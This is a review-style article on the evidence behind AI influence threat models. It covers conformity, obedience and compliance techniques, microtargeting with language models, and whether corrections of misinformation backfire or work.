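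Earlier experiments with robots had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one robot version of Asch's experiment that found no significant conformity, another that did find it, and a study in which children conformed while adults tended to resist.

Together, the experiments support the idea that apparent agreement influences people somewhat, especially on factual questions they are unsure about. They give less support to the idea that a fake majority can easily change someone's political values. Researchers could test this more directly by showing people the same arguments from either one account or many seemingly human ones, then asking for their views in private some days later.

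### Obedience and compliance techniques

Threat models about fraud or a single official depend on whether people act. Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s measured this by having an experimenter tell participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In the best-known version, 65% continued to the maximum shock. In 2014, Haslam and colleagues combined 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6% did so overall. Burger found obedience close to Milgram's in a 2009 partial replication that stopped well before the maximum.

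Dissent also reduced obedience in Milgram's experiments. When two other people refused to continue, only 10% of participants gave the maximum shock. His participants were in a laboratory, where an experimenter backed by an institution kept telling them to go on. A chatbot doesn't normally have that authority. One that posed as somebody's manager might have some of it, but Milgram's results can't show how much.

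Persuasion courses also teach the foot-in-the-door technique, in which the persuader gets agreement to a small request before making a larger one. Meta-analyses have found an average effect of about *r* = .15 to .17. By Funder and Ozer's shortcut, about 58 people in 100 would agree to the larger request after the small one, compared with 42 without it. But in one meta-analysis, nearly half the individual studies showed no effect or an effect in the wrong direction, so the technique isn't dependable.

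In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a request so large that the other person refuses, then makes a smaller one that looks like a concession. In a 2021 direct replication by Genschow and colleagues, the technique raised agreement from 34% to 51%. Feeley and colleagues reviewed the research in 2012 and found that the technique made people more likely to agree, but had no statistically significant effect on whether they did what they had agreed to do. A fraudster gains little if the victim agrees to a bank transfer but never makes it.

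Both techniques need an exchange between two parties, so they are more relevant to chatbot conversations than to posts in a feed. One common explanation for door-in-the-face is that people feel they owe a concession to someone who has just made one. That may work for a chatbot that passes for a human, but experiments with human requesters can't show whether people feel they owe anything to a chatbot they know is a machine.

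## Microtargeting and personalised messages

Personalisation assumes that people differ in what persuades them, and that a campaign therefore does better if it fits its message to each person. Social proof and the foot-in-the-door technique, by contrast, are supposed to work on almost anyone. Language models make personalised campaigns more worrying because they can write a separate message for every voter at almost no cost.

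Microtargeting combines choosing recipients carefully with tailoring messages to them, and either can work without the other. Someone who wants to lower the other side's turnout has to reach its supporters, but could send them all the same discouraging message. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect but did affect mobilisation in particular subgroups. This result is a good reason to choose recipients carefully, but it doesn't show that each needs a different message.

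The claim about personalised messages is that a message fitted to a person persuades that person more than the best general message would. This can be true only if people differ in which arguments they find most convincing, because otherwise the best general message would also be the best message for each person. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite research suggesting that political messages tend to have broadly similar effects on people of different ages, sexes and backgrounds.

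### Compared with what?

Suppose the operators of the data-centre campaign write a message for pensioners about living on a fixed income, another for environmentalists about emissions, and a general one about rising bills. Pensioners who see no message rate their agreement at 50 out of 100, on average. Those who get the environmental message average 53, those who get the general one 56, and those who get the one written for pensioners 57.

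The fitted message therefore beats no message by 7 points, the wrong message by 4 and the general message by 1. A researcher could truthfully report any of these numbers, but only the 1-point difference measures what the campaign gained by fitting its message instead of sending everyone the same one. Even that comparison is misleading if the general message was badly written, because a better one might have scored 58.

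Comparing AI with human writers doesn't test the claim either. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI ads fitted to people's personalities with ads by human experts, and participants preferred the AI ads 51.1% of the time. This nearly even split suggests that AI can write such ads about as well as people can, but it doesn't show whether fitting the ads to personality made a difference.

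### Personality-matched ads on Facebook

The best-known evidence for personalised messages predates ChatGPT. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports on three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by the pages they had liked. Fans of the science-fiction series *Stargate*, for example, tended to be introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

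In the largest campaign, for a British beauty retailer, the researchers wrote some ads for introverted women and others for extraverted women, then showed both kinds to both audiences. Women who saw an ad that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one, but no more likely to click. The campaign reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, with about 15 per 100,000 people for the matched ads and about 10 for the mismatched ads.

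Those figures compare the right ad with the wrong one. The purchases per 100,000 people in each group also allow a rough comparison with a single ad for everyone:

| | Introverted audience | Extraverted audience |
|---|---|---|
| Ad written for introverts | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| Ad written for extraverts | 8.1 | 14.4 |

If the retailer had shown both audiences the ad for introverts, it would have had about 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people. Matching produced 15.1, or 11% more, a much smaller gain than 54%. With so few purchases, even the 11% could easily be due to chance.

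In the campaign for a crossword app, the researchers matched ads to openness, a trait involving curiosity and a taste for novelty. Matched ads led to 1.31 times as many installations as mismatched ones. But the gain came entirely from people low in openness. The ad written for them also did slightly better than the high-openness ad among people high in openness, though that difference was well within chance. Showing everyone the low-openness ad would have worked at least as well as matching.

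The puzzle game campaign had a more suitable comparison. Its audience was mostly introverted, and the researchers tested a quiet message about winding down after a hard day against the company's usual one, which began "Ready? FIRE!" The quiet ad led to 15% more installations. It may have done better because it suited introverts or because it had more general appeal. Matz and colleagues offer supplementary evidence that general appeal doesn't fully explain the result, but the company's usual ad may not have been the best general ad available.

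Eckles and colleagues raised a different objection, about who saw the ads. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's algorithm selects which members of it see each ad, based partly on the ad's content. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that an ad's effect therefore can't be separated from the effect of how the platform selected its viewers. If the algorithm happened to show the matched ads to keener shoppers, those ads would sell more even if their wording made no difference. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, in *Reply to Eckles et al*, accepted that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but thought they were unlikely to explain this pattern of results. The researchers still found matching effects after adjusting for age, but they couldn't adjust for all the information available to the algorithm.

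### What Cambridge Analytica claimed and did

Most people heard of psychological targeting through Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. That year, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said the firm could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. According to Hackenburg and Margetts, it used data from 50 million Facebook users to target political ads. *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical* summarises press interviews with Christopher Wylie, a former employee, about how the firm obtained the Facebook data unethically and built psychological profiles of 230 million Americans. The firm closed in 2018, after the scandal.

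The idea came from the same research tradition as the Facebook experiments. David Stillwell, one of Matz's co-authors, had created the app that collected the personality questionnaires and likes the experiments relied on. Stanford Graduate School of Business says another co-author, Michal Kosinski, never worked for Cambridge Analytica, but he told the school that psychological targeting was effective "as a tool of digital mass persuasion".

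A voter's profile alone doesn't show that an ad based on it will change the voter's mind. To test this, the firm would have had to send ads fitted to their profiles to some randomly chosen voters and good general ads to others, then compare the two groups. Press reports also alleged that one of the 2016 campaigns had used psychological profiles to keep people from voting, but Matz and colleagues wrote that it was uncertain whether this was true. Taking people's data seriously violated their privacy whether or not the ads worked. The scandal showed what a campaign was willing to try, so it is much stronger evidence for a threat model's assumptions about intent than for its assumptions about effect.

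### GPT-4's general messages did as well

Language models made it far easier to test tailored messages against good general ones, because the same model can write both. Hackenburg and Margetts did this with 8,587 Americans and GPT-4, then the strongest publicly available model. Participants gave ten personal details, including their age, sex, education, religion and party. Most then read an argument of about 200 words for a position on one of four issues. GPT-4 had written the argument either to persuade people in general, or using between one and nine of the participant's own details, or using details that were wrong. A control group read nothing.

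On average, the general messages raised agreement by 6.20 percentage points, the correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between the general and the correctly tailored messages was not statistically significant. Tailoring messages to nine details worked no better than tailoring them to one.

The messages about support for NATO show that the apparent benefit of microtargeting depends on what it is compared with. The general message raised agreement by 8.4 points, significantly more than the 5.6 points for messages fitted to the right person. Messages fitted to the wrong person raised it by only 1.0 point, so an experiment with just the two fitted groups would have seemed to strongly support microtargeting.

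A tailored message can persuade less than a general one if the model has to guess what a reader, such as a 61-year-old religious conservative, wants to hear. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what such groups believe, or treated everyone in a group as if they held its most common view. Which arguments worked best on these issues may also have depended little on who was reading them.

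Teeny and Matz, who later co-authored work on personality matching, objected that the messages were barely personalised and that demographic details were the wrong data. They thought richer psychological information would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their result didn't prove AI personalisation useless, but pointed out that party, age and race strongly shape political attitudes and that campaigns can get this information much more easily than psychological profiles. The experiment is a good test of what an ordinary campaign could have done in 2023, but a weaker test of what an operator with better data could do.

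Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, got a similar result with a somewhat different design. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 people and another on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing position. It wrote a general message, wrote one tailored to the participant's traits and beliefs, or held one of two kinds of short conversation. Nearly all the approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither tailoring nor conversation added a detectable gain, although the researchers had predicted that the general message would be the weakest of the four.

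The researchers also checked GPT-4's messages and found that the general and fitted versions differed in presentation, but one-sentence summaries of their arguments were much alike. The study is therefore a clean test of whether presenting an argument differently to different people helps, but a less thorough test of whether people need different arguments. The pensioners' message in the data-centre example was supposed to work by using a different argument.

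An operator could also test which arguments work on whom, instead of asking a model to guess. Tappin and colleagues did roughly this in 2023, testing messages in advance and using machine learning to select the ones that worked best for people with particular demographic and political traits. Hackenburg and Margetts call it the most extensive evaluation of microtargeting up to then, and report that it found a significant advantage over untargeted strategies, but only on some issues. That makes sense if targeting depends on people being persuaded by different reasons. When some people care about cost and others about fairness, an operator can send each group a different argument, but this would gain little on an issue where one argument appeals to nearly everyone.

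### GPT-4 in debates, and a correction

The most widely quoted evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended an assigned side for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

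When GPT-4 had information about the participants it debated, the odds that they would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a person without that information. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. The same information did not make human opponents detectably more persuasive.

This comparison changes two things at once, because it sets a personalised AI against an unpersonalised human. Comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it isolates the effect of personalisation. The original paper reported that this difference was statistically significant (*P* = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error. The odds were 48.7% higher with the information, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6%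 higher (*P* = 0.07).

By the same conversion as before, personalised GPT-4 would beat plain GPT-4 about 60% of the time, with a plausible range from 49% to 69%. The change from 0.04 to 0.07 hardly alters the strength of the evidence, which was already thin, but the researchers can no longer claim to have shown that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The gain could still be large or zero. They also found that GPT-4's debate texts had very similar linguistic features with and without the personal information, though those measures wouldn't necessarily reveal a well-chosen argument.

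### Ads that people like and ads that work

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported that ChatGPT could write effective messages from a one-line description of a person's personality or values. In seven experiments with 1,788 people in total, 20 of the 33 effects they measured were significant. But most of the experiments tested whether people preferred messages matched to their own traits over messages matched to other traits, and the researchers acknowledge that these results can't show whether matching helps or mismatching hurts.

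Their final study did compare personalised ads with general ones. ChatGPT wrote each of 297 people an ad for a weekend in Rome based on that person's most distinctive trait. People whose first ad was personalised rated it 0.31 SD more effective than people whose first ad was general, and said they would spend $117 more on the trip. For Nike sneakers, the differences were smaller and not significant. The general ads may have been a weak comparison, because they came from prompts as simple as "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome".

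People can also rate an ad as persuasive without being persuaded by it. In a stricter experiment by the same team, where each person saw only one version of a message, matching raised ratings of effectiveness but had no significant effect on what people said they would pay or donate. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) also relies on ratings. In its two experiments, with 440 and 804 people, participants rated real political ads as somewhat more persuasive when the ads suited their level of openness, but neither experiment measured whether their political opinions changed.

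Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested personalised messages with real but very small donations. Participants read appeals from cancer charities and could give away some or all of a ten-cent bonus. Some appeals were general, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different kind of person. In one experiment, with 642 people, appeals tailored to the reader did better than general ones. In the other, with 658, they didn't, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse.

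### A test on Meta's platforms

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), tested tailored ads on Meta's platforms in Britain rather than in a survey. The ads promoted a non-political newspaper article to women, men, young adults or people over 55. For each group, the researchers ran a picture without text, a general ad written by a language model, and three tailored ads. One tailored ad adapted the tone, another added a theme that might interest the group, and the third emphasised parts of the article that suited the group. The researchers measured engagement, meaning likes, shares, comments and saves.

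None of the three kinds of tailoring had a significant overall effect, and the groups responded differently. The tailored ads got a reaction from 25–27% of the women they reached, compared with 21% for the general ad, but the picture alone got 26%, so the higher rates don't show that tailoring worked. Among people over 55, the ad with an adapted tone got 14%, compared with 19% for the general ad.

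The experiment has the same weakness as the Facebook campaigns of 2017, because Meta's algorithm still determined who saw each ad within its audience. El Fraihi and colleagues acknowledge this and don't present the results as the effect of the wording alone. They also ran ads with no instructions about age or gender to measure what the algorithm did. An ad written in a tone for women reached an audience that was 54% male, compared with 63% for the picture alone. For two of the three ads written for people over 55, that group's share of the audience fell from 14% to 8%. An operator who fits a message to a group can therefore change who receives it, sometimes reducing that group's share of the audience.

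In a separate survey of 800 people, most groups preferred the general ad, but that preference didn't predict which ads got more engagement on the platform. Engagement is an imperfect measure too, because people can share an ad they disagree with or change their minds without clicking anything.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Researchers still summarise this literature in different ways. In 2025, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, called the persuasive benefits of microtargeting "well-established". *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* (2026) treats the early null result as overtaken by stronger recent evidence. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes positive results but notes that large studies found little advantage over strong general prompts. Setting the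 experiments side by side makes the conflict look smaller:

| Experiment | Fitted message compared with | Outcome | Data used for fitting | Gain from fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, 2017, beauty and crossword ads | Ad for the opposite personality | Purchases and installations | One trait, inferred from likes | 54% and 31% more |
| Matz and colleagues, 2017, puzzle game | Company's usual ad | Installations | One trait, inferred from likes | 15% more |
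| Matz and colleagues, 2024, final study | Ad from a one-line prompt | Ratings and stated willingness to pay | One trait, from a questionnaire | Yes for a trip, none detected for sneakers |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 without the data | Agreement after a debate | Six personal details | Unclear |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4's general message | Agreement | One to nine personal details | None detected |
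| Argyle and colleagues | GPT-4's general message | Change in attitudes | Traits and beliefs | None detected |
| Caffier and colleagues | General appeal | Small donations and ratings | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | In one of two experiments |
| El Fraihi and colleagues | General ad | Engagement | Age group or gender | None detected overall |

Personalised messages show the clearest gains when researchers compare them with mismatched or basic general messages, and when they measure ratings, small purchases or app installations. The gains mostly disappeared when researchers compared personalised arguments with strong general ones and measured political attitudes. Much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) and Lin and colleagues (2025), which tested chatbot conversations, also found at most small gains from personalisation.

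The kind of data used to tailor messages may also explain some of the difference. The most favourable studies fitted messages to personality, while the null results come mainly from studies that used demographic and political details. But the personality studies also tended to have weaker comparisons and outcomes that were easier to change, so it isn't clear whether personality data work better or whether an effect was just easier to find in those experiments. An experiment could settle this by giving some people political messages fitted to their personality, others messages fitted to their demographics, and the rest a strong general message.

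### How small a gain the null studies could have missed

In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, the reported *P* value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −3.6 to +0.9 percentage points for the average difference between fitted and general messages. The data are therefore compatible with fitted messages being anywhere from a good deal worse than general ones to about 15% better. The upper limit of +0.9 is for the average across the four issues; on digital privacy, where fitted messages did slightly better, it is about +4 points.

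Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that they might have missed gains of 1 to 1.5 points. The general message moved attitudes by only about 3 points, so a gain of 1.5 would increase the effect by about half. The field test could have missed even larger gains. Each of its ads reached between 480 and 820 people, which leaves a margin of error of about 5 percentage points on any single comparison, and only about one person in five reacted to an ad at all.

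Detecting small gains reliably takes large experiments. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs almost 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain. Asking people's opinions both before and after the message reduces that number, but few studies of personalisation have come close to it.

A gain that size could still matter in a close election. If a general message changes the minds of 30 people in every thousand it reaches, a 15% improvement would change four or five more. Since AI can tailor messages at almost no cost, an operator might as well do it. But most of the effect would come from the general message, which needs no personal data. Laws that keep such data from campaigns may be worthwhile for privacy, and they would make it harder to choose recipients, but they would probably do much less to reduce the messages'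 persuasiveness.

### What a long personal history might add

The models in these experiments had only a few demographic details, some political attitudes or a single personality trait to work with. An AI assistant with a long record of someone's conversations could also draw on which worries keep coming back, whose opinions the person respects and which arguments have changed their mind before. Using those past arguments would be closer to Tappin and colleagues' approach, because it relies on evidence of what works rather than assumptions based on a label such as a personality trait.

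The finding that nine details worked no better than one is weak evidence about such a history, since all nine were of the same general kind. More information also doesn't always help. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a full personality profile, it wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a message for the whole person, so they went back to using one trait at a time. They used GPT-3.5, and today's models would presumably do better. Hackenburg and Margetts likewise suggested that their result might be a lower limit on what microtargeting with language models can achieve.

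Argyle and colleagues point out that their participants had a single encounter of a few minutes at most, and that repeated contact or hard-to-get background information might have more effect. Over months of use, an assistant could try one argument and, if it failed, try another. Most of the experiments also fixed in advance the position or product that participants read about. A real campaign could give each voter a different reason to dislike the same candidate, or make promises to one group that it would never make in front of another.

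A fair test would need people who had used an assistant for a long time and agreed to share their histories with researchers. The same model would argue for the same position with each of them, using their own history, somebody else's or none. The researchers would need the group with somebody else's history to tell whether the content of the record had helped or whether the model simply writes differently when it has more to read. Without the group with no history, they would be back to comparing a message tailored to the person with one tailored to somebody else.

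## The backfire effect and whether corrections work

People who believe a false claim can still learn that it is false. But for years, many journalists and researchers feared that corrections often backfire, leaving people more convinced of the false claim. That fear came largely from a 2010 paper about a few hundred American students.

None of the threat models above depends on the backfire effect. But if it were common, fact-checking would do more harm than good, and anyone running an influence campaign could rely on critics' corrections to reinforce its claims.

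### Nyhan and Reifler's experiments

In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave students at a Catholic university in the Midwest mock news articles containing a misleading claim by a politician. Some students, chosen at random, also read a correction immediately after the claim.

In the first experiment, 130 students read about a speech in which President Bush defended the invasion of Iraq in words that could suggest Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some also read a correction, which described an official report that had found no stockpiles and no active weapons programme. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read no correction agreed that Iraq had such weapons and hid or destroyed them just before the invasion, compared with 64% of those who read the correction. Among everyone else, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it.

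The experiment included only 33 conservatives, so the jump from 32% to 64% amounts to four or five people answering differently. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 65 percentage points. Nyhan and Reifler analyzed all the students' answers on a five-point agreement scale and did find that the correction's effect depended significantly on ideology.

Nyhan and Reifler ran more experiments in 2006 with 197 students. One corrected the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. Among 60 conservatives, 36% of those who didn't see the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 67% of those who did. But when they repeated the Iraq experiment with a simpler article and question, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. They suggest this may have been because the Bush administration had by then moved away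 from the weapons as its reason for the war, though the new wording may also have mattered. Another experiment corrected the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research, which liberals were more likely to believe. The correction worked on conservatives and moderates. It had no detectable effect on liberals, so it didn't backfire. A footnote mentions one more experiment, on a claim from a Michael Moore film, which had no significant results important to the paper.

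Two of the five corrections backfired, both among conservatives, and one of those two didn't backfire when retested a few months later. Nyhan and Reifler had claimed only that corrections can backfire "in several cases". Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, complains that later research and media coverage made the finding sound far more general than it was.

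### Threatened beliefs and familiar myths

Nyhan and Reifler's explanation is that people argue against the correction. A conservative who reads that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction may think of reasons why the report could be wrong, and end up with more arguments for the original belief in mind than before. Psychologists call this a worldview backfire effect, because the correction threatens beliefs that matter to the person. Distrust of the news source doesn't explain it as well, since a reader who only distrusts a newspaper should ignore its correction instead of believing the original claim more strongly. Labeling the articles as from the *New York Times* rather than Fox News also made no detectable difference in the 2006 experiments. Nyhan and Reifler still expected people to give in once the contrary information was clear or plentiful enough.

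The other proposed mechanism is familiarity rather than threat. A correction such as "the COVID-19 vaccine will not alter your DNA" repeats the idea it denies, and repetition makes statements seem truer. Readers might later remember the link between vaccines and DNA but forget the "not". The most often cited evidence for this familiarity backfire effect is an unpublished paper by Skurnik and colleagues. They found that people who had read a pamphlet of vaccine "myths versus facts" viewed vaccines less favourably than people who had never seen it.

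The worldview and familiarity explanations imply that corrections backfire on different kinds of claims, so a fact-checker who accepted both would have reason to leave almost all claims uncorrected. If the worldview explanation is right, corrections should backfire on beliefs that people hold strongly and care about. The familiarity explanation implies that the risk is greatest for obscure claims, because a correction may be the first that many readers hear of them.

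### Failures to find it again

The largest search for backfire is Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). In five experiments, they showed 10,100 people misleading statements, mostly by politicians, and corrections. According to The Logic of Science's *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026), none of the 52 corrections backfired. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly moved beliefs towards the facts on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. People resisted corrections of their own side's politicians somewhat more, but the difference was not large.

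In an earlier draft, Wood and Porter did find one backfire. The journalism institute Poynter (2016) reported that they had by then tested 36 topics on 8,100 people, and that only the correction about Iraqi weapons had backfired. The effect disappeared when they phrased that correction more simply. Nyhan and Reifler's second Iraq experiment had also used simpler wording, so the original result may have depended on the wording of the article or question.

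Researchers have had as little success reproducing the familiarity version. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, in *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation*, failed to reproduce a 2017 finding by Pluviano and colleagues that correcting vaccine myths backfired. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, tested the case where a backfire should be most likely, when people read a correction without having seen the false claim. The corrections didn't backfire immediately or after a week. In a further experiment, one measure suggested a backfire among people who had reason to doubt the correction, but a second measure didn't confirm it.

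These results fit the earlier finding that repetition doesn't make a statement seem truer if people learn it is false when they first see it. Repeating a myth may make it more familiar, but labeling it "false" seems to outweigh that familiarity.

Some researchers still think the backfire effect is real in limited circumstances, and the experiments can't rule that out. Wood and Porter recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so their participants had a reason to read each correction to the end. Probably few of them were devoted believers in the claims at issue. But Nyhan and Reifler's participants, undergraduates earning course credit, weren't devoted believers either, and the effect was supposed to show up in people like them.

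### How unreliable answers imitate backfire

*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the reliability of the survey questions may explain why some researchers saw backfire and others didn't. A question is reliable if people answer it similarly each time they are asked. Their answers may vary because the wording is vague or because they have no firm opinion.

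Suppose a correction lowers everybody's belief in a claim by one point on a scale from 0 to 10. If each answer varies around the person's real belief with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about 8 people in 100 will give a higher rating after the correction than before it. With a standard deviation of 2 points, about 36 in 100 will. A researcher who counted those 36 people would report widespread backfire, although the correction had worked on all of them. Without a correction, about 50 in 100 would give a higher rating the second time, but the researcher would need a comparison group that received no correction to see this.

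Swire-Thompson and colleagues ran two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, in which participants rated their belief in 21 false claims, on topics from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether the British spread Marmite is mainly made of meat. Some then read corrections of about 60 words, while a control group read none. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. On average, belief fell much more among people who had read corrections, and no claim backfired more often in that group than in the control group.

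Claims with less reliable ratings produced more apparent backfires. The correlation between reliability and backfire rate was −.61 in one experiment and −.73 in the other. Contrary to the worldview explanation, the backfire rate was unrelated to how important people thought a claim was or how strongly they had believed it. Novel claims and those most open to the illusory truth effect had higher backfire rates, but neither factor consistently explained anything beyond what reliability explained.

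The correlation rests on only 21 claims, and the researchers observed reliability instead of varying it. The explanation also fits Nyhan and Reifler's results only loosely, because they compared separate groups and didn't ask anyone the same question twice. But they did measure each belief with a single question. An earlier review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that single-question measures accounted for 81% of reported backfires but only half of the measures reviewed. Noise in a single question distorts results most in small groups, and every worldview backfire the reviewers knew of came from a subgroup analysis.

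### Chan and Albarracín's null result

Even if corrections don't backfire, they might achieve nothing. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (June 2023), Chan and Albarracín combined experiments with about 60,000 participants on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. They concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science did not, on average, succeed. Chan said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release, *Research Identifies Factors That Make Correcting Misinformation About Science More Successful*, that people believe the misinformation "as much before as after the debunk".

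Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argued in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this null result came from combining two different measurements. In the data-centre example, suppose people who never saw the campaign's posts rate their agreement at 50 out of 100 on average, people who saw them average 55, and people who saw them and then read a correction average 52. The correction effect is the 3-point difference between the second and third groups. The persistence effect is the 2-point difference between the third and first groups, which is the part of the false belief that survived the correction.

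Chan and Albarracín counted correction effects as positive and persistence effects as negative, then combined them into a "debunking effect." With equal weights, the example gives (3 − 2) ÷ 2, or half a point, which looks like almost nothing even though the correction undid most of the campaign's effect. If the corrected group had averaged 52.5, the result would have been zero, so a debunking effect of zero means that corrections removed half of the damage. A correction that did nothing would score −2.5.

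Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend the measure and say that a negative debunking effect would signal backfire. But if the corrected group in the example had averaged 54, the debunking effect would have been −1.5 even though the correction had lowered belief by a point. That isn't backfire in the usual sense, in which people believe the claim more strongly after the correction.

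Chan and Albarracín give better reasons for combining the measurements. Only 28% of the experiments reported both, so analyzing either one alone would have left out many studies. Their preregistered aim was to find out what makes corrections more or less successful, and more data helps with that. They also found signs of publication bias in opposite directions. Small studies with weak correction effects seemed to be missing, as if researchers who study corrections didn't publish their failures, and so did small studies with weak persistence effects. When they combined the two sets of results, the distribution looked more balanced.

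This is a good reason to suspect that the correction effect is inflated, but a weaker reason to trust the combined number. Adding two sets skewed in opposite directions makes the total look balanced without removing the skew from either. By the same argument, the persistence effect is probably inflated too, so less misinformation may survive correction than the studies suggest.

The dispute then turned to how other researchers had understood the 2023 paper. Butler and colleagues found that 18 of 52 citing papers used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect on science misinformation. Chan and Albarracín recounted and accepted only six, rejecting several of the others because they had cited the debunking effect, not the correction effect. One rejected paper, Vendeville (2023), describes debunking as "not only ineffective on average" but often counterproductive. Readers could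 hardly be expected to know that "debunking" had a technical meaning in the original 2023 paper, and Chan's own remark in the press release invited the same interpretation. In the reply, Chan and Albarracín write that they "never suggested that corrections had no effect".

### Why the published figures differ

Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis reported a debunking effect of 0.19 SD. They later found mistakes in how they had coded some effect sizes, and the corrected figure was 0.11 SD. Neither figure differs significantly from zero. Butler and colleagues used the old figure in a preprint, *Corrections are Effective for Science Misinformation*, and the new one in the published version.

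The separate estimates also vary because they come from different statistical models. Chan and Albarracín used a model that treats the effect sizes as independent. In *Meaningless Means #4* (2025), Joe Simmons, a behavioural scientist who co-writes the blog Data Colada, used one that allows for several effect sizes coming from the same study.

| Measure | Data | Estimate (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Debunking effect | Original, 205 effect sizes | 0.19 |
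| Debunking effect | Corrected, 245 effect sizes | 0.11 |
| Correction effect | Corrected, Chan and Albarracín's model | 0.39 |
| Correction effect | Corrected, Simmons' model | 0.48 |
| Persistence effect, counted as negative | Corrected, Chan and Albarracín's model | −0.34 |
| Persistence effect, counted as negative | Corrected, Simmons' model | −0.39 |

On an evenly split question, a correction effect of 0.39 SD would move about 15 people in 100 from belief to disbelief. Corrections have worked considerably better in other areas. An earlier meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues found effects above 1 SD, and in the press release Chan gives reports of accidents and political events as examples of misinformation that is easier to correct. People have less reason to defend something they just read about a warehouse fire than a belief about vaccines they have held for years.

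Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original analysis with the same data and code and confirmed the main results. But the effect became significant with other meta-analytic methods, which is another reason not to treat the null result as settled.

Simmons compares the debunking effect to a diet. Someone who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five did lose weight, but averaging the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost would make it seem that they hadn't. Chan and Albarracín replied that they had used an established multivariate method, not a simple average. The distinction hardly matters here, because Simmons calculated the simple average and got almost the same number.

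His broader objection also applies to the more encouraging figures. The experiments tested different corrections of different claims on different people, and some may have been badly designed, so he warns readers against citing any of the averages, including his own. This is a stronger reason to distrust the size of the effect than its direction, because experiments as different as Wood and Porter's and Swire-Thompson and colleagues' also found that corrections usually reduce belief. But nobody can tell from a figure like 0.39 how much a particular correction would achieve.

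According to the press release, corrections also seemed to work better when they explained in detail why a claim was false and when the subject wasn't politically polarised. These comparisons between studies can't prove what caused the difference, and they combine correction and persistence effects. But fact-checkers lose little by giving more detail.

### What survives a correction and whom it reaches

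People often keep using a false claim in their reasoning after accepting that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and it is much better established than the backfire effect. Someone might agree that a politician never took a bribe and still feel that the politician is somehow shady. An influence campaign could therefore gain from a lie even if every newspaper exposed it.

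Nyhan thinks false beliefs persist mainly for reasons other than backfire. The effect of a correction often fades, and politicians and news outlets keep repeating claims that their audiences like. A correction also has to reach the people who need it. If it removes three of the campaign's five points but reaches only one in ten of those who saw the posts, it undoes 6% of the average effect. It is therefore still plausible that corrections would fail, as the threat model assumes, but more because of audiences and timing than because people refuse to accept facts.

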